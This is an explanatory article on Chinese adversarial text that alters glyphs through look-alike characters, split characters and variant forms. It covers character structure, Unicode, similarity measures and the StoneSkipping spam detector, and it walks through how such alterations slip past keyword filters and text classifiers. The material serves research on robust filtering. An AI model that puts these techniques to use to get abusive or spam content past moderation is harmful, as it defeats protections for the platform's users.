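# Look-alike characters, split characters and variant forms in Chinese adversarial text

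## How Chinese characters are built and how classifiers read them

Chinese adversarial text is Chinese writing altered so that a computer model misjudges it but a human reader can still understand it. Some alterations replace characters with others that sound alike. Others rely on the glyph, the visible shape of a character. Internet users alter glyphs as slang, spammers and abusers do it to get past automatic filters, and researchers do it to test those filters.

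The harmless sentence 周末我们去公园种树 ("At the weekend we are going to the park to plant trees") can illustrate the three main ways of altering glyphs.

| Alteration | Altered sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike substitution | 周未我们去公园种树 | 末 ("end") becomes 未 ("not yet") |
| Character splitting | 周末我们去公园种木又寸 | 树 ("tree") becomes 木, 又 and 寸, side by side |
| Variant swap | 周末我们去公园种樹 | 树 becomes its traditional form, 樹 |

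A fluent reader may well miss a look-alike character, needs a moment to read a split one, and will take a variant form for the spelling used in Taiwan or Hong Kong. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists eight alterations, of which these three are the visual ones. The other five use pronunciation, word order or emoji.

### Components and radicals

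Strokes, the single marks of a pen, combine into components, and the same components appear in many characters. 明 ("bright") consists of 日 and 月, and 思 ("think") of 田 and 心. Components can contain other components, so 想 ("want") divides into 相 above 心, and 相 divides into 木 beside 目. How far to divide a character depends on the purpose, so there is no single correct list of components. A 1997 Chinese government standard for information processing lists 560 basic components, which are enough to build all 20,902 characters in the set it covers.

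A radical is a heading under which Chinese dictionaries traditionally file characters. Many modern dictionaries sort by romanised pronunciation instead and keep the radicals as an index. Xu Shen's dictionary *Shuowen Jiezi*, from the Eastern Han dynasty, had 540 radicals, and the Kangxi dictionary of the Qing dynasty had 214. The Hong Kong Education Bureau's *漢字的部首和部件*, a guide for teaching pupils who are not native speakers, distinguishes radicals, which are dictionary categories, from components, which are units of construction. Dictionaries file 樹 under 木, together with 林 ("woods") and 果 ("fruit"). Only some components are also radicals. When the Bureau takes 偉 ("great") apart, only two of the pieces, 人 and 口, are radicals. Papers on adversarial text mostly ignore the distinction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe splitting characters into radicals in *Argot*, one of the first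 automated attacks on Chinese text, but they mean components.

Shared components are the main source of look-alikes. More than half of the characters in common use combine a component that suggests the meaning with one that suggests the sound. In 江 (*jiang*, "river"), the left side, 氵, stands for water, and the right side, 工 (*gong*), once indicated the pronunciation. Many characters can share the same sound component. For example, 清 ("clear"), 请 ("ask"), 情 ("feeling") and 晴 ("sunny") all contain 青 and are all pronounced *qing*, differing at most in tone. Swapping one for another keeps both the look and the sound close to the original, so the change can count as both a visual and a phonetic alteration.

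A writer can also drop a component. Yang and colleagues give the example 也塘里的水很清 ("the water in the pond is very clear"), in which 池 ("pond") has lost its water component and become 也 ("also"). For characters too simple to lose a part, they substitute a character with similar strokes, such as 此 ("this") for 比 ("compare").

### Layouts, and which characters split cleanly

The components of a Chinese character are arranged within a square in a small number of layouts. Left-right characters include 好, 精 and 树, the last with three components in a row. In top-bottom characters such as 思 and 忘, one component sits above another. Enclosing characters wrap one component around another, completely in 国, on three sides in 问, and on two sides in 病 and 这. Characters like 末 and 未 have crossing strokes and do not divide into components, so a writer can replace them but not split them.

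Splitting a character writes its components in a line, which in modern Chinese usually runs from left to right. Characters whose components already sit side by side are therefore easier to read when split. 精 ("refined") has 米 to the left of 青, so in 米青 the components keep their order and only widen to fill a square each. 树 splits the same way into 木又寸, or into 木对 if the writer doesn't also split 对 into 又 and 寸. 忘 ("forget") has 亡 on top of 心, so a reader of 亡心 has to restack the components. In traditional vertical typesetting, 忘 would be easier to read when split than 精.

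Zhang and colleagues split only left-right characters and partly enclosed ones, reasoning that these confuse readers less. Partly enclosed characters are an intermediate case. Yang and colleagues write 病 ("illness") as 疒丙, which moves 丙 out from under 疒 but keeps the reading order.

The pieces must also be possible to type. 木, 又 and 寸 are ordinary characters. 疒 and 礻 (the left side of 神, "spirit") never stand alone in modern writing, but both exist as separate symbols in computer character sets, and Yang and colleagues use both. A split with such pieces is easier to spot than 米青, because these pieces don't appear in normal sentences.

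### One character, one number

Computers store text as numbers. Under Unicode, the standard that almost all of them now follow, every character has its own number, usually written in base 16. 未 is 672A and 末 is 672B. They are adjacent because the standard arranges characters in dictionary order, and both consist of 木 plus one stroke. The numbers do not encode visual similarity. For example, 冑 ("helmet") and 胄 ("descendant") are hard to tell apart in small print, but their numbers, 5191 and 80C4, are some 12,000 places apart.

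Elaborate rules determine which shapes get their own number. ISO/IEC's *Procedure for the unification and arrangement of CJK ideographs* (2020), part of the international standard that parallels Unicode, separates characters with unrelated histories even if they look alike, such as 士 ("soldier") and 土 ("earth"), which differ in the length of the bottom line. Related shapes get separate numbers if they differ in the number, position or internal structure of their components. 峰 and 峯, both "peak", count as two characters because the same components are side by side in one and stacked in the other. Small differences of typeface, such as a stroke that runs slightly too far, do not count. The one large exception is that where an older national standard already had two numbers for what the rules would treat as one shape, both were kept so that files could pass between the old system and the new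 without loss. 黃 and 黄 ("yellow") have separate numbers only for this reason. Unicode also has two blocks of compatibility characters, most of them duplicates or variants of characters that have a number elsewhere.

A program that searches a message for 周末 compares the numbers that encode the characters, so it does not match 周未. It ignores resemblance unless someone supplies that information separately, for instance as a table of look-alikes or as pictures of the characters. Variant forms such as 树 and 樹 also fail to match, because they are stored as unrelated numbers even though they are the same word to a reader.

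### Why English misspelling is a poor guide

Research on adversarial text began with English, where a writer can add, drop or change a letter in a word and readers can still recognise it. *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the extended journal version of *Argot*, gives the examples "f oolish", "folish" and "fo0lish" for "foolish". None of these is in a dictionary, and any keyboard can produce them.

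Ordinary typed Chinese can contain a wrong character but not a malformed one. Replacing the left side of 池 ("pond") can produce another real character, such as 地 ("ground") or 他 ("he"), or a shape that is in no dictionary and has no Unicode number, which can be written by hand but not typed. Chinese teachers call a real character in the wrong place 别字 and a malformed character 错字. Unicode has symbols for describing a character it lacks, such as ⿰ for a left-right layout, but software displays the description as it stands and does not assemble the character.

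Deletion also transfers badly from English to Chinese. Liu and colleagues point out that "folish" still reads as "foolish", whereas deleting 不 from 不好 ("bad") leaves 好 ("good"). They compare character splitting to putting a space inside an English word. The two look similar, but splitting 精 produces 米 ("rice") and 青 ("green"), while the fragments of an English word usually mean nothing. A writer who alters Chinese characters therefore chooses from a nearly fixed stock of real symbols, most of which already have another use. That stock contains thousands of look-alike pairs, while earlier attacks on English had tried only three (1 and l, O and o, a and @).

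### From characters to a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a hotel review. Abuse detection usually works the same way, with the labels toxic and non-toxic. Developers train the program on texts that people have labelled. For a new text, it typically computes a confidence for each label and returns the label with the highest confidence.

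Before any of that, a tokenizer cuts the text into units. Chinese, unlike English, has no spaces between words to cut at. A character-based model treats every character as a unit, so the sentence about the park becomes nine units. A word-based model first runs a segmentation program, which guesses where the words begin and end: 周末 / 我们 / 去 / 公园 / 种 / 树. The guess depends on recognising the words, so an altered character can also disrupt the units on either side of it.

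The model then looks up each unit in its vocabulary, the fixed set of units for which it has embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one unit, and training adjusts these lists so that units that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues attacked used 300 numbers per unit. The model bases all later computation on these lists, so it no longer has access to the character's shape.

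Many models replace every unit missing from their vocabulary with the same unknown token, which has a single embedding, so two different rare characters become identical input. Some tokenizers instead break these units into pieces smaller than a character. Vocabularies are likely to have gaps because there are tens of thousands of Chinese characters. A set of nearly 10,000 covers everyday use across East Asia, so developers have little reason to include the rest.

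The three alterations change a model's input in different ways. 未 is a common character, so a character-based model will have an embedding for it that reflects the meaning "not yet". 周未 probably never appeared as a word in a word-based model's training data. 木又寸 replaces one familiar character with three familiar characters that mean nothing together. Whether 樹 is in the vocabulary depends on how much traditional text the developer collected. Researchers have had to measure how each alteration affects the embeddings numerically.

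### Adversarial text and its measures

Liu and colleagues define adversarial text formally. Let *f* be a classifier that gives a text *x* the label *y*, and suppose an attacker alters *x* to produce *x′*. Then *x′* is adversarial if *f*(*x′*) differs from *y* and readers still take *x′* to mean what *x* meant. A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "sports" for a report on finance.

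Both conditions matter. If an alteration turns a text into gibberish, its label may well change, but that is not a failure of the classifier. A program can check the first condition, that the label changes, but only human readers can check the second, that the meaning survives. The second does not require the alteration to go unnoticed. Readers of 木又寸 can see that a character has been split, but the text still qualifies as long as they understand "tree".

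In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, structure and training data, and can calculate directly how strongly each character or word affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the results. That is often enough to find the important words, by deleting one word at a time and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Some services make this harder by returning only a label or limiting the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues considered only the black-box setting in 2020, because owners usually customise the models they deploy. The journal version of their paper added the white-box setting.

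Almost every paper on these attacks reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts whose label changed as the attacker wanted. The rate depends on which texts count as attacked. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack overturns 80 of those. The success rate is 89% of the reviews it had right, or 80% of all of them. Mistakenly counting the ten original errors as successes gives 90%.

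The perturbation rate is the share of a text's characters that the attacker altered. Liu and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, excluding texts on which the attack failed. Yang and colleagues, who built a test set rather than an attack on a particular model, kept the average below 30% so that the sentences would stay readable. Character splitting makes the rate ambiguous because it lengthens the text. In the sentence about the park, splitting 树 alters one of the nine original characters, or 11%, but three of the eleven characters in the altered sentence are new, or 27%. Replacing 末 with 未 also gives a rate of 11%, though a reader is far more likely to notice 木又寸.

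## Look-alike and split characters before 2019: slang, spam and typing errors

Chinese writers were splitting characters long before text filters existed. The *Book of the Later Han*, the official history of a dynasty that ended in 220 CE, records a children's rhyme about the warlord Dong Zhuo (董卓) containing the phrases 千里草 ("thousand-mile grass") and 十日卜 ("ten days' divination"). 千, 里 and the grass component 艹 form 董, and 十, 日 and 卜 form 卓. The compilers remark that people normally split characters from the top down, but the rhyme starts at the bottom of both, and they read this as an omen of a subject rising against his ruler.

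In the 2000s, writing online in "Martian script" (火星文) became fashionable among teenagers in Taiwan and, soon afterwards, in mainland China. The script mixed rare and traditional characters, look-alikes, phonetic symbols, foreign letters and emoticons. One typical alteration added a component to a character, as in 莪 (a kind of wormwood) for 我 ("I"). By 2006 Martian script was so well known that Taiwan's university entrance examination included a question on it, which drew public complaints. Teenagers used it mostly for style and to keep parents and teachers from understanding their messages, so it did not matter if strangers could not understand it either.

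Someone who wants to get a message past a keyword filter to the general public needs substitutes that ordinary readers can recognise. The best-known example is 目田 for 自由 ("freedom"), which was in circulation by the early 2010s. Removing the tip that sticks out at the top of each character in 自由 leaves 目田, which means "eye field". Because that phrase is nonsense, readers look for another interpretation and find a familiar word with nearly the same outline. A keyword filter misses 目田 until its operator adds it to the list.

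Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping*, give an example from a text message in which a supposed shopkeeper promises a refund. The sender writes 江 ("river") for 红 ("red") in 红包, the red packet in which Chinese people give money, and 薇 (a fern) for 微 in the name of the messaging app WeChat. 江 looks like 红, while 薇 looks like 微 and is pronounced the same. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the online retailer Alibaba, observe that spammers usually alter only the most sensitive words, because the customer still has to understand the rest.

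### Look-alike tables from spelling research

A program that detects or generates such substitutions needs a table of which characters look alike. The early tables came from research on spelling mistakes rather than spam. A Chinese pupil who writes 構買 for 購買 ("purchase") has chosen a real character that resembles the right one, and teachers test for this by asking pupils to find the wrong character in a sentence. Liu and Lin (2008), in *Using Structural Information for Identifying Similar Chinese Characters*, wanted a program that would suggest plausible wrong characters for such tests and similar characters for psychologists' reading experiments. Handwriting recognition researchers already had sets of confusable characters, but had compiled them by hand.

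Chao-Lin Liu's group at National Chengchi University in Taipei then studied the mistakes people make. Liu, Tien and colleagues (2009), in *Capturing Errors in Written Chinese Words*, analysed 3,208 reported errors. Among middle-school pupils' errors, 80% were related to pronunciation and 30% to the composition of the characters. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2010), in *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Simplified Chinese Words*, took 621 errors from two internet lists, one from entrance examinations for senior high schools and one from the schools themselves. Two native speakers classified the errors, attributing 83% to similar sound and 48% to similar shape, including 35% attributed to both. Only about 13% involved shape alone. Most of the look-alikes that pupils confuse are pairs like 清 and 请, which share a sound component. A table drawn from pupils' errors will contain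 few pairs like 江 and 红, where the shared part no longer indicates a common pronunciation.

To test their program, Liu and colleagues had it list up to 30 look-alikes for each character that pupils had got wrong. For the 300 errors related to shape, the best version's list included the wrong character the pupil had used 88% of the time. A list of characters with the same radical and stroke count, the grouping used in an ordinary dictionary index, included it only 1.3% of the time.

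The tables reached a wider audience through SIGHAN, the Chinese-language group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which ran a spelling-correction contest in 2013. The test sentences came from the examination essays of 13- and 14-year-olds, and the organisers gave participants lists of similar characters, called "confusion sets" (Wu, Liu and Lee, 2013, *Chinese Spelling Check Evaluation at SIGHAN Bake-off 2013*). These lists came from work that Chao-Lin Liu's group had published in 2011. The look-alike list for 可 ("can") has 14 characters, including 何, 河, 奇 and 寄. All of them contain 可, sometimes inside a larger component. Of the 13 teams that submitted results, 12 used the lists.

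A long list is of limited use if it doesn't show which entries are likely. *Building a Confused Character Set for Chinese Spell Checking* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents ranked lists for 4,743 common characters. Each candidate's score is the number of times people had made that mistake in the SIGHAN training data, plus a shape score and a sound score. For 買 ("buy") and 賣 ("sell") the total is 13 + 0.66 + 0.93 = 14.59, and each list keeps at most the top 20. Lee and colleagues tested the lists on 2,773 errors from the contests of 2013 to 2015, scoring each by the position of the right correction: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Their lists averaged 0.42, against 0.13 for the 2011 look-alike lists and 0.20 for the best of the 2011 sound lists. Much of that advantage probably comes from the error counts, which outweigh the similarity scores whenever a mistake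 is common. Because those counts came from the same series of contests as the test errors, the comparison is little help in judging whether their measure of shape is any better.

Decomposition dictionaries list the components of each character but don't record which characters look alike. Lee and colleagues took their components from the Master Ideographs Seeker, a database of Taiwan's National Development Council. Programmers also share such lists freely. For *Argot*, Zhang and colleagues used the simplified-character file from the "chaizi" (拆字, "splitting characters") project, which a user named kfcd keeps on GitHub. Each line gives a character followed by its components, so a program can look up a split directly but has to compare entries to find look-alikes.

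### Comparing components, descriptions and codes

The simplest way to compare the shapes of two characters is to count the components they share. Lee and colleagues divide this count by the number of different components in the two characters together, a ratio known as the Jaccard index. 腦 ("brain") and 惱 ("annoyed") have five components each and share four, so together they have six different components and score 4/6, or 0.67. Lee and colleagues treat a pair as similar in shape if it scores above 0.5.

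The score depends on how finely the dictionary divides characters. 清 and 请 score 1/3 if 青 stays whole, but 2/4 if the dictionary splits it into upper and lower halves. The position of the components does not affect the score. 杏 ("apricot") is 木 above 口 and 呆 ("dull") is 口 above 木, so the pair scores 1, although few readers would confuse them.

Unicode's description symbols can record a character's layout. With ⿰ for left-right and ⿱ for top-bottom, 清 becomes the string ⿰氵青 and 请 becomes ⿰讠青. A program then computes the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Here the distance is one. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.67. 杏 (⿱木口) and 呆 (⿱口木) now need two changes out of three symbols, so their similarity falls to 0.33, which is closer to a reader's impression.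 But every change counts equally. The two forms of "peak", 峰 (⿰山夆) and 峯 (⿱山夆), also differ by one symbol and score 0.67, and replacing 氵 with 冫, which has one dot fewer, counts as much as replacing it with 火.

Liu and Lin instead used the codes that people type characters with. In the Cangjie input method, a typist builds characters from 24 basic elements, each with its own key. The code for 搞 ("do") is 手卜口月 and the code for 篙 ("punt pole") is 竹卜口月, where 卜口月 stands for the shared component 高. Cangjie shortens codes to fit a limit of five keys, so the same component can be coded in different ways. For example, 巠 appears as 一一 in the codes for 頸 and 勁 but as 一女一 in those for 脛 and 徑. Liu and Lin restored the full code, 一女女一, in all four. They also labelled each character with one of nine layouts and divided its code into up to three parts to match.

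In 2010, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of scoring these expanded codes. The characters 相 ("mutual"), 箱 ("box") and 想 ("want") show how they differ, if one takes the codes from the 2008 paper:

| Character | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 相 | 木 | 月山 | |
| 箱 | 竹 | 木 | 月山 |
| 想 | 木月山 | 心 | |

Their basic score counts the keys in parts that match exactly. 相 and 箱 score 3 because they share the parts 木 and 月山. 相 and 想 score 0 because the code treats the upper half of 想 as a single part, 木月山, which matches neither 木 nor 月山. A refined score adds one point if a matching part occupies the same place in both characters and another if the layouts also agree.

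The last version corrects the score of 0 for 相 and 想. It joins the parts of each character's code back into one string, 木月山 for 相 and 木月山心 for 想, and measures overlap in two ways: the longest unbroken run of keys in both strings, and the longest sequence in both when gaps are allowed. Dice's coefficient for each overlap is twice its length divided by the combined length of the strings, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Both overlaps are three keys long, so both coefficients are 6/7. Liu and colleagues multiply the coefficient for the unbroken run by 10 and the other by 5, and add the results to the refined score, which raises the score for 相 and 想 from 0 to 12.9. They say they chose the multipliers by rule of thumb. The basic score captured 78% of the shape errors in their data. The refined score, which rewards matching positions without measuring overlap, captured 71%, and the last version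 captured 88%.

Cangjie codes are a poor measure of similarity for simple characters, and Liu and Lin list 未 and 末 among the awkward pairs. 未 is coded 十木 and 末 is coded 木十, the same two keys in reverse. The longest sequence they share is one key, so the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, no higher than for many pairs that nobody would confuse. For characters with few strokes, the 2010 paper recommends codes that record the strokes in writing order. A widely used scheme numbers strokes by type: 1 for horizontal, 2 for vertical, 3 for falling to the left, 4 for a dot or a stroke falling to the right, and 5 for any stroke that turns. Both 未 and 末 are then coded 11234, so their similarity is 1, the maximum.

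The Cangjie codes rate 未 and 末 as only half alike, although they are one of the closest-looking pairs in the language. Their stroke codes are identical, because the codes omit stroke length, the only difference between the two characters. A component dictionary does no better. If it leaves both characters whole, they share nothing and score 0, and if it describes each as 木 plus a horizontal stroke, they score 1.

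### Comparing pictures

A program can avoid codes by drawing both characters and comparing the images. Liu and Lin considered this in 2008 but decided against it, partly because of the computation required. They put the number of pairs among some 5,000 everyday characters at 25 million. They were also concerned that two characters may have the same component in different places, so a program would have to shift the images to find it.

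Computing power has since removed the first objection. Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, describe a method that Steffen Eger and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The program draws each character as an image of 24 by 24 pixels and writes the rows one after another, which produces a list of 576 numbers. It then computes the cosine between two lists: multiply them position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists as vectors. For black-and-white images with equal amounts of black, the result is simply the share of black pixels that coincide. A coarse drawing of 未 (left) and 末 (right) on a grid of 7 by 7 shows the principle:

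```
...#...     ...#...
.#####.     #######
...#...     ...#...
#######     .#####.
..###..     ..###..
.#.#.#.     .#.#.#.
#..#..#     #..#..#
```

Each drawing has 23 black squares, and 21 of them coincide, so the similarity is 21/23, or 0.91. That is much closer to a reader's judgement than 0.5 or 1. But the second objection still holds. If the drawing of 未 is moved one column to the right, only 12 of its squares coincide with the original, so 未 has a similarity of 0.52 with itself.

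To find look-alike characters, Liu, Jiang and Wu trained a neural network to recognise 4,378 characters from images of 100 by 100 pixels, with each character centred and drawn 320 times in different fonts, sizes and rotations. They then compared characters using the values the network computes just before its final classifying layers, which reflect a character's shape more than its label. Each method suggested up to 20 replacements for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters, and three volunteers picked out those that looked similar to the original. They accepted 697 from the network and 572 from the pixel method, so they rejected many suggestions even from the network. The tests covered only English text, and the paper leaves Chinese, whose characters have far more intricate shapes, to future work.

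Zhang and colleagues trained a Siamese network directly on look-alikes. Such a network consists of two copies of one network with identical parameters. Each copy converts the image of one character into a list of features, and the distance between the two lists determines a similarity score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the shared parameters so that similar characters end up close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Zhang and colleagues used three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges and crossings, with 64 filters in the first and 128 in each of the other two. After each layer, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in every small area, so small shifts matter less. For training, they took 16,008 pairs of similar characters from another open list on GitHub.

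Their program takes a character apart with the chaizi file, then replaces, removes or adds a component, and keeps the combinations that form a real character. It runs this network only on these candidates and picks the one most similar to the original. It can therefore choose only characters that the dictionary connects to the original through their components.

*Siamese CNN*, an independent reproduction posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an idea of how well such a network learns. Its builder rendered characters from the same open list at 200 by 200 pixels and trained the network on 50,000 triplets, each with a character, a look-alike and a character that doesn't resemble it. On 10,000 test triplets, the network placed the look-alike closer to the original character in 90% of cases, or 57% when it had to be closer by half the margin used in training. Both percentages measure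 agreement with the list, whose makers decided what counts as similar. Ranking dozens of candidates that all share a component with the original is also harder than telling a look-alike from an unrelated character.

Work on deliberate alterations soon adopted these tables and scores, which attackers use to choose replacements and defenders use to reverse those replacements. For example, *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024) takes its look-alikes from SimilarCharacter, an open dataset whose similarities come from an image-processing library.

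### StoneSkipping and camouflaged spam

In a 2019 paper, Jiang and colleagues applied the scores to spam. They reasoned that spammers constantly invent new alterations, so some will always be missing from a classifier's training data. They therefore gave the classifier a map of possible alterations in advance.

The map is a graph of 25,949 characters, with links between those that resemble each other in sound or shape. Each link has a similarity score. Jiang and colleagues compared sound using pinyin, the standard romanisation, including the tone. They compared shape using stroke codes and the letter codes of the Zhengma input method. For example, 课 ("lesson") and 裸 ("bare") both contain 果, and their stroke codes, 4525111234 and 4523425111234, end in the same eight digits. Their Zhengma codes, SKF and WTKF, share two of five different letters, a Jaccard index of 0.4. The graph has 7,705,051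 links, of which 5.8 million come from Zhengma, 1.5 million from pinyin and 0.4 million from strokes. A character has 297 variants on average, and one has 2,332. No reader would recognise the original character from most of these variants, so the model has to learn which links matter.

The algorithm first takes random walks through the graph, moving from one similar character to another, with ten walks of 80 steps from each character. It then gives similar embeddings to characters that often appear on the same walks. It also sorts characters into 500 "variation families", much as a topic model infers topics from words that occur together in documents, and adds a weighted average of the family embeddings to each character's own. The families are meant to capture common patterns of variation and play down rare ones.

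The second stage combines this graph embedding, *G*, with an ordinary text embedding, *T*:

*N* = *P* × *T* + (1 − *P*) × *G*

For each character, the model computes *P*, a list of weights between 0 and 1, from *G* and *T*, so the mixture can favour meaning for one character and resemblance for another. A two-layer language model then processes the combined embeddings of the whole message in both directions to take account of context, and a small classifier labels the message as spam or normal.

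Jiang and colleagues tested the model on two collections labelled by professionals. One has 97,780 text messages, where the spam is mostly false advertising and scams, and the other has 74,598 product reviews, where the spam is mostly abuse. They trained the model on half of each collection and tested it on the other half, with slightly more normal texts than spam in both halves. Only the test halves contained altered characters. This makes the test harsh, since a company that filters spam would normally have some altered messages to learn from.

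The table gives accuracy and the F1 score. Accuracy is the share of texts labelled correctly. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are spam with the share of spam that the model flags.

| Method | Text messages: accuracy | Text messages: F1 | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipgram (text only) | 0.807 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.560 |
| CWE (text only, for Chinese) | 0.751 | 0.674 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
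| Pycorrector (spelling correction) | 0.782 | 0.727 | 0.688 | 0.549 |
| Node2vec (graph only) | 0.835 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.736 |
| Metapath2vec++ (graph only) | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.790 | 0.740 |
| StoneSkipping, graph part only | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.756 |
| StoneSkipping, complete | 0.851 | 0.832 | 0.854 | 0.822 |

The complete StoneSkipping model came first on every measure, beating the best rival's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on text messages and 6.2 on reviews. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its lead is larger on reviews because they have richer content and more complex alterations. The rival graph methods all used the graph that Jiang and colleagues had built, so comparing them with the text-only methods indicates what the graph itself contributes. The best graph rival was more accurate than the best text-only method by 3.1 points on text messages and 1.2 on reviews. Most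 of StoneSkipping's gain over the text-only methods on reviews therefore came from how it uses the graph and combines it with text. Simply joining the graph and text embeddings end to end gave an accuracy of 0.811 on reviews, no better than the graph part alone.

Correcting the spelling before classifying did poorly. Pycorrector, a program that uses a language model to replace unlikely characters, came last on reviews. Jiang and colleagues conclude that spelling correction cannot deal with deliberate alterations, and add that all other rivals did better. But in their figures for text messages, Pycorrector was more accurate than five of the other twelve methods. They also tried only one correction program and did not include BERT, the pretrained language model that Google had released the year before, although they discuss it.

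The accuracy figures cover altered and unaltered texts together, so they do not give the share of altered spam that the model caught. Two examples in the paper suggest why combining text and graph information helps. A graph-only method caught the message with 江 for 红, which a text-only method missed. The text-only method caught an abusive review in ordinary characters that the graph-only method missed. StoneSkipping labelled both correctly. The complete model's embeddings also reflect both kinds of information, since the three nearest neighbours of 运 ("move") include 转 ("transmit"), which is close in meaning, and 云 ("cloud"), which is close in shape and sound.

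Each link in the graph joins one character to one other, so the graph can connect 树 to its look-alikes but not to its split form 木又寸, which is three characters long.

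## What embedding models do with unseen, split and look-alike characters

Jiang and colleagues gave their spam classifier a graph of similar characters because ordinary embeddings don't encode a character's shape. Without such a graph, the effect of an altered character depends on which embeddings the classifier looks up for it.

Suppose a program labels product reviews as positive or negative, and its embedding for each character is a single number (a real model would use hundreds). The program averages the numbers for all characters in a review, adds a constant called the bias, and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. For the review 很好用 ("very easy to use"), we use invented values of 0.2 for 很 ("very"), 2.0 for 好 ("good"), 0.3 for 用 ("use") and −0.5 for the bias. The result is (0.2 + 2.0 + 0.3) / 3 − 0.5 = 0.333, so the label is positive.

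Now a writer replaces 好 with 妤, a rare character used mainly in women's names, whose right half is 予 instead of 子. The writer could instead split 好 into 女子, which is itself a word meaning "woman". In this example, 妤, 女, 子 and the unknown token all score 0.

| Text | Scores | Average | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 很好用 | 0.2, 2.0, 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.333 | positive |
| 很妤用, with 妤 in the vocabulary | 0.2, 0, 0.3 | 0.167 | −0.333 | negative |
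| 很妤用, with the unknown token for 妤 | 0.2, 0, 0.3 | 0.167 | −0.333 | negative |
| 很女子用 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.125 | −0.375 | negative |

In the second row, the program retrieves the embedding of a different character, 妤, which has no connection to the embedding of 好. Because 妤 hardly ever appears in reviews, its score is still 0 after training. A more common look-alike would add its own meaning. If the writer chose 奸 ("treacherous") and its score were −1.0, the result would fall to −0.667.

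The third row gives the same result, but here the program also treats 妤 the same as every other missing character. This matters when a developer tries to repair the program by training it on reviews with 妤 in place of 好. The training will raise the score of 妤 if it is in the vocabulary, but otherwise it will raise the score of the unknown token, and with it the score of every other missing character. The score of 0 for the unknown token is realistic, since Liu and colleagues represented every unknown character by a list of zeros in their 2020 experiments with English look-alike letters. Accuracy in those experiments fell steeply as they altered more letters.

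Splitting 好 into 女 and 子 replaces its embedding with those of two common characters, which reflect the meanings "woman" and "child". Both score 0 in the example, but 女 might well have acquired a different score from clothing reviews. The split also adds a character to the text, which lowers the average further and moves 用 from third place to fourth. A program that only averages ignores position, but most real classifiers process characters in order or in small groups, so the changed neighbours of 很 and 用 can also affect their output.

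One alteration was enough because the review had only one strongly positive character. The longer review 很好用很好 ("very easy to use, very good") scores 0.44. Replacing one 好 with 妤 lowers the score to 0.04, which is still positive, and replacing both lowers it to −0.36.

### Gaps in the vocabulary

A word-based model can lose more from one altered character than a character-based model does. It might store a single embedding for 方便 ("convenient"). If a writer changes 方 to its look-alike 万 ("ten thousand"), 万便 is not a word, so the model loses the whole of 方便 even though 便 is intact. The segmentation program may also cut 万便 into two single characters, each with an unrelated meaning. A character-based model loses only what 方 contributed.

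Word vocabularies leave out rare words on purpose. Su and Lee (2017), in *Learning Chinese Word Representations From Glyphs Of Characters*, trained embeddings on a newspaper archive of 317 million words and dropped every word that occurred 25 times or fewer, which left 158,565. A newly invented misspelling cannot be among them. CWE, one of the methods Jiang and colleagues compared, adds the average of a word's character embeddings to the word's own embedding. A program could use that average alone for a missing word, but for 万便 half of the average would come from 万.

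Character vocabularies have gaps too. *Glyph-aware Embedding of Chinese Characters* (Dai and Cai, 2017) used a vocabulary of 4,000 characters and one class for unknown characters, although the Chinese government's table of standard characters lists 8,105. Traditional forms such as 樹 also need their own embeddings.

### Bytes instead of an unknown token

Most current large language models avoid the unknown token by falling back on bytes. A byte is a unit of storage with 256 possible values, and UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses three bytes for most Chinese characters. The tokenizer's vocabulary contains all 256 byte values and many longer sequences that were frequent in the text used to build it. A common character such as 好 has its own token in any tokenizer built from much Chinese text. A rare character without its own token enters the model as separate bytes, or as a two-byte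 piece and a single byte.

In base 16, the bytes of 好 are E5 A5 BD and those of 妤 are E5 A6 A4. If 妤 becomes three tokens that each score 0, the toy classifier's result is (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.3) / 5 − 0.5 = −0.4. The model still receives enough information to identify the character, so with sufficient examples it could learn what the sequence means. But a rare character provides few examples, and none of its bytes stands for the component 予. The bytes do carry some information about the radical, because Unicode follows dictionary order. Of the 4,096 characters that begin with the byte E5, the 64 that begin with E5 A6 all belong to the radical 女.

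How many characters a tokenizer cuts up depends on the text its developers built it from. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in samples of web text, the tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mainly on English, needed about 1.7 tokens per Chinese character, while one token covered nearly four characters of English. Tokenizers built from more Chinese text cut up far fewer characters, and many have single tokens for common words such as 我们 ("we"). Altering a character in such a word breaks up the token for the whole word, much as it does in a word-based model.

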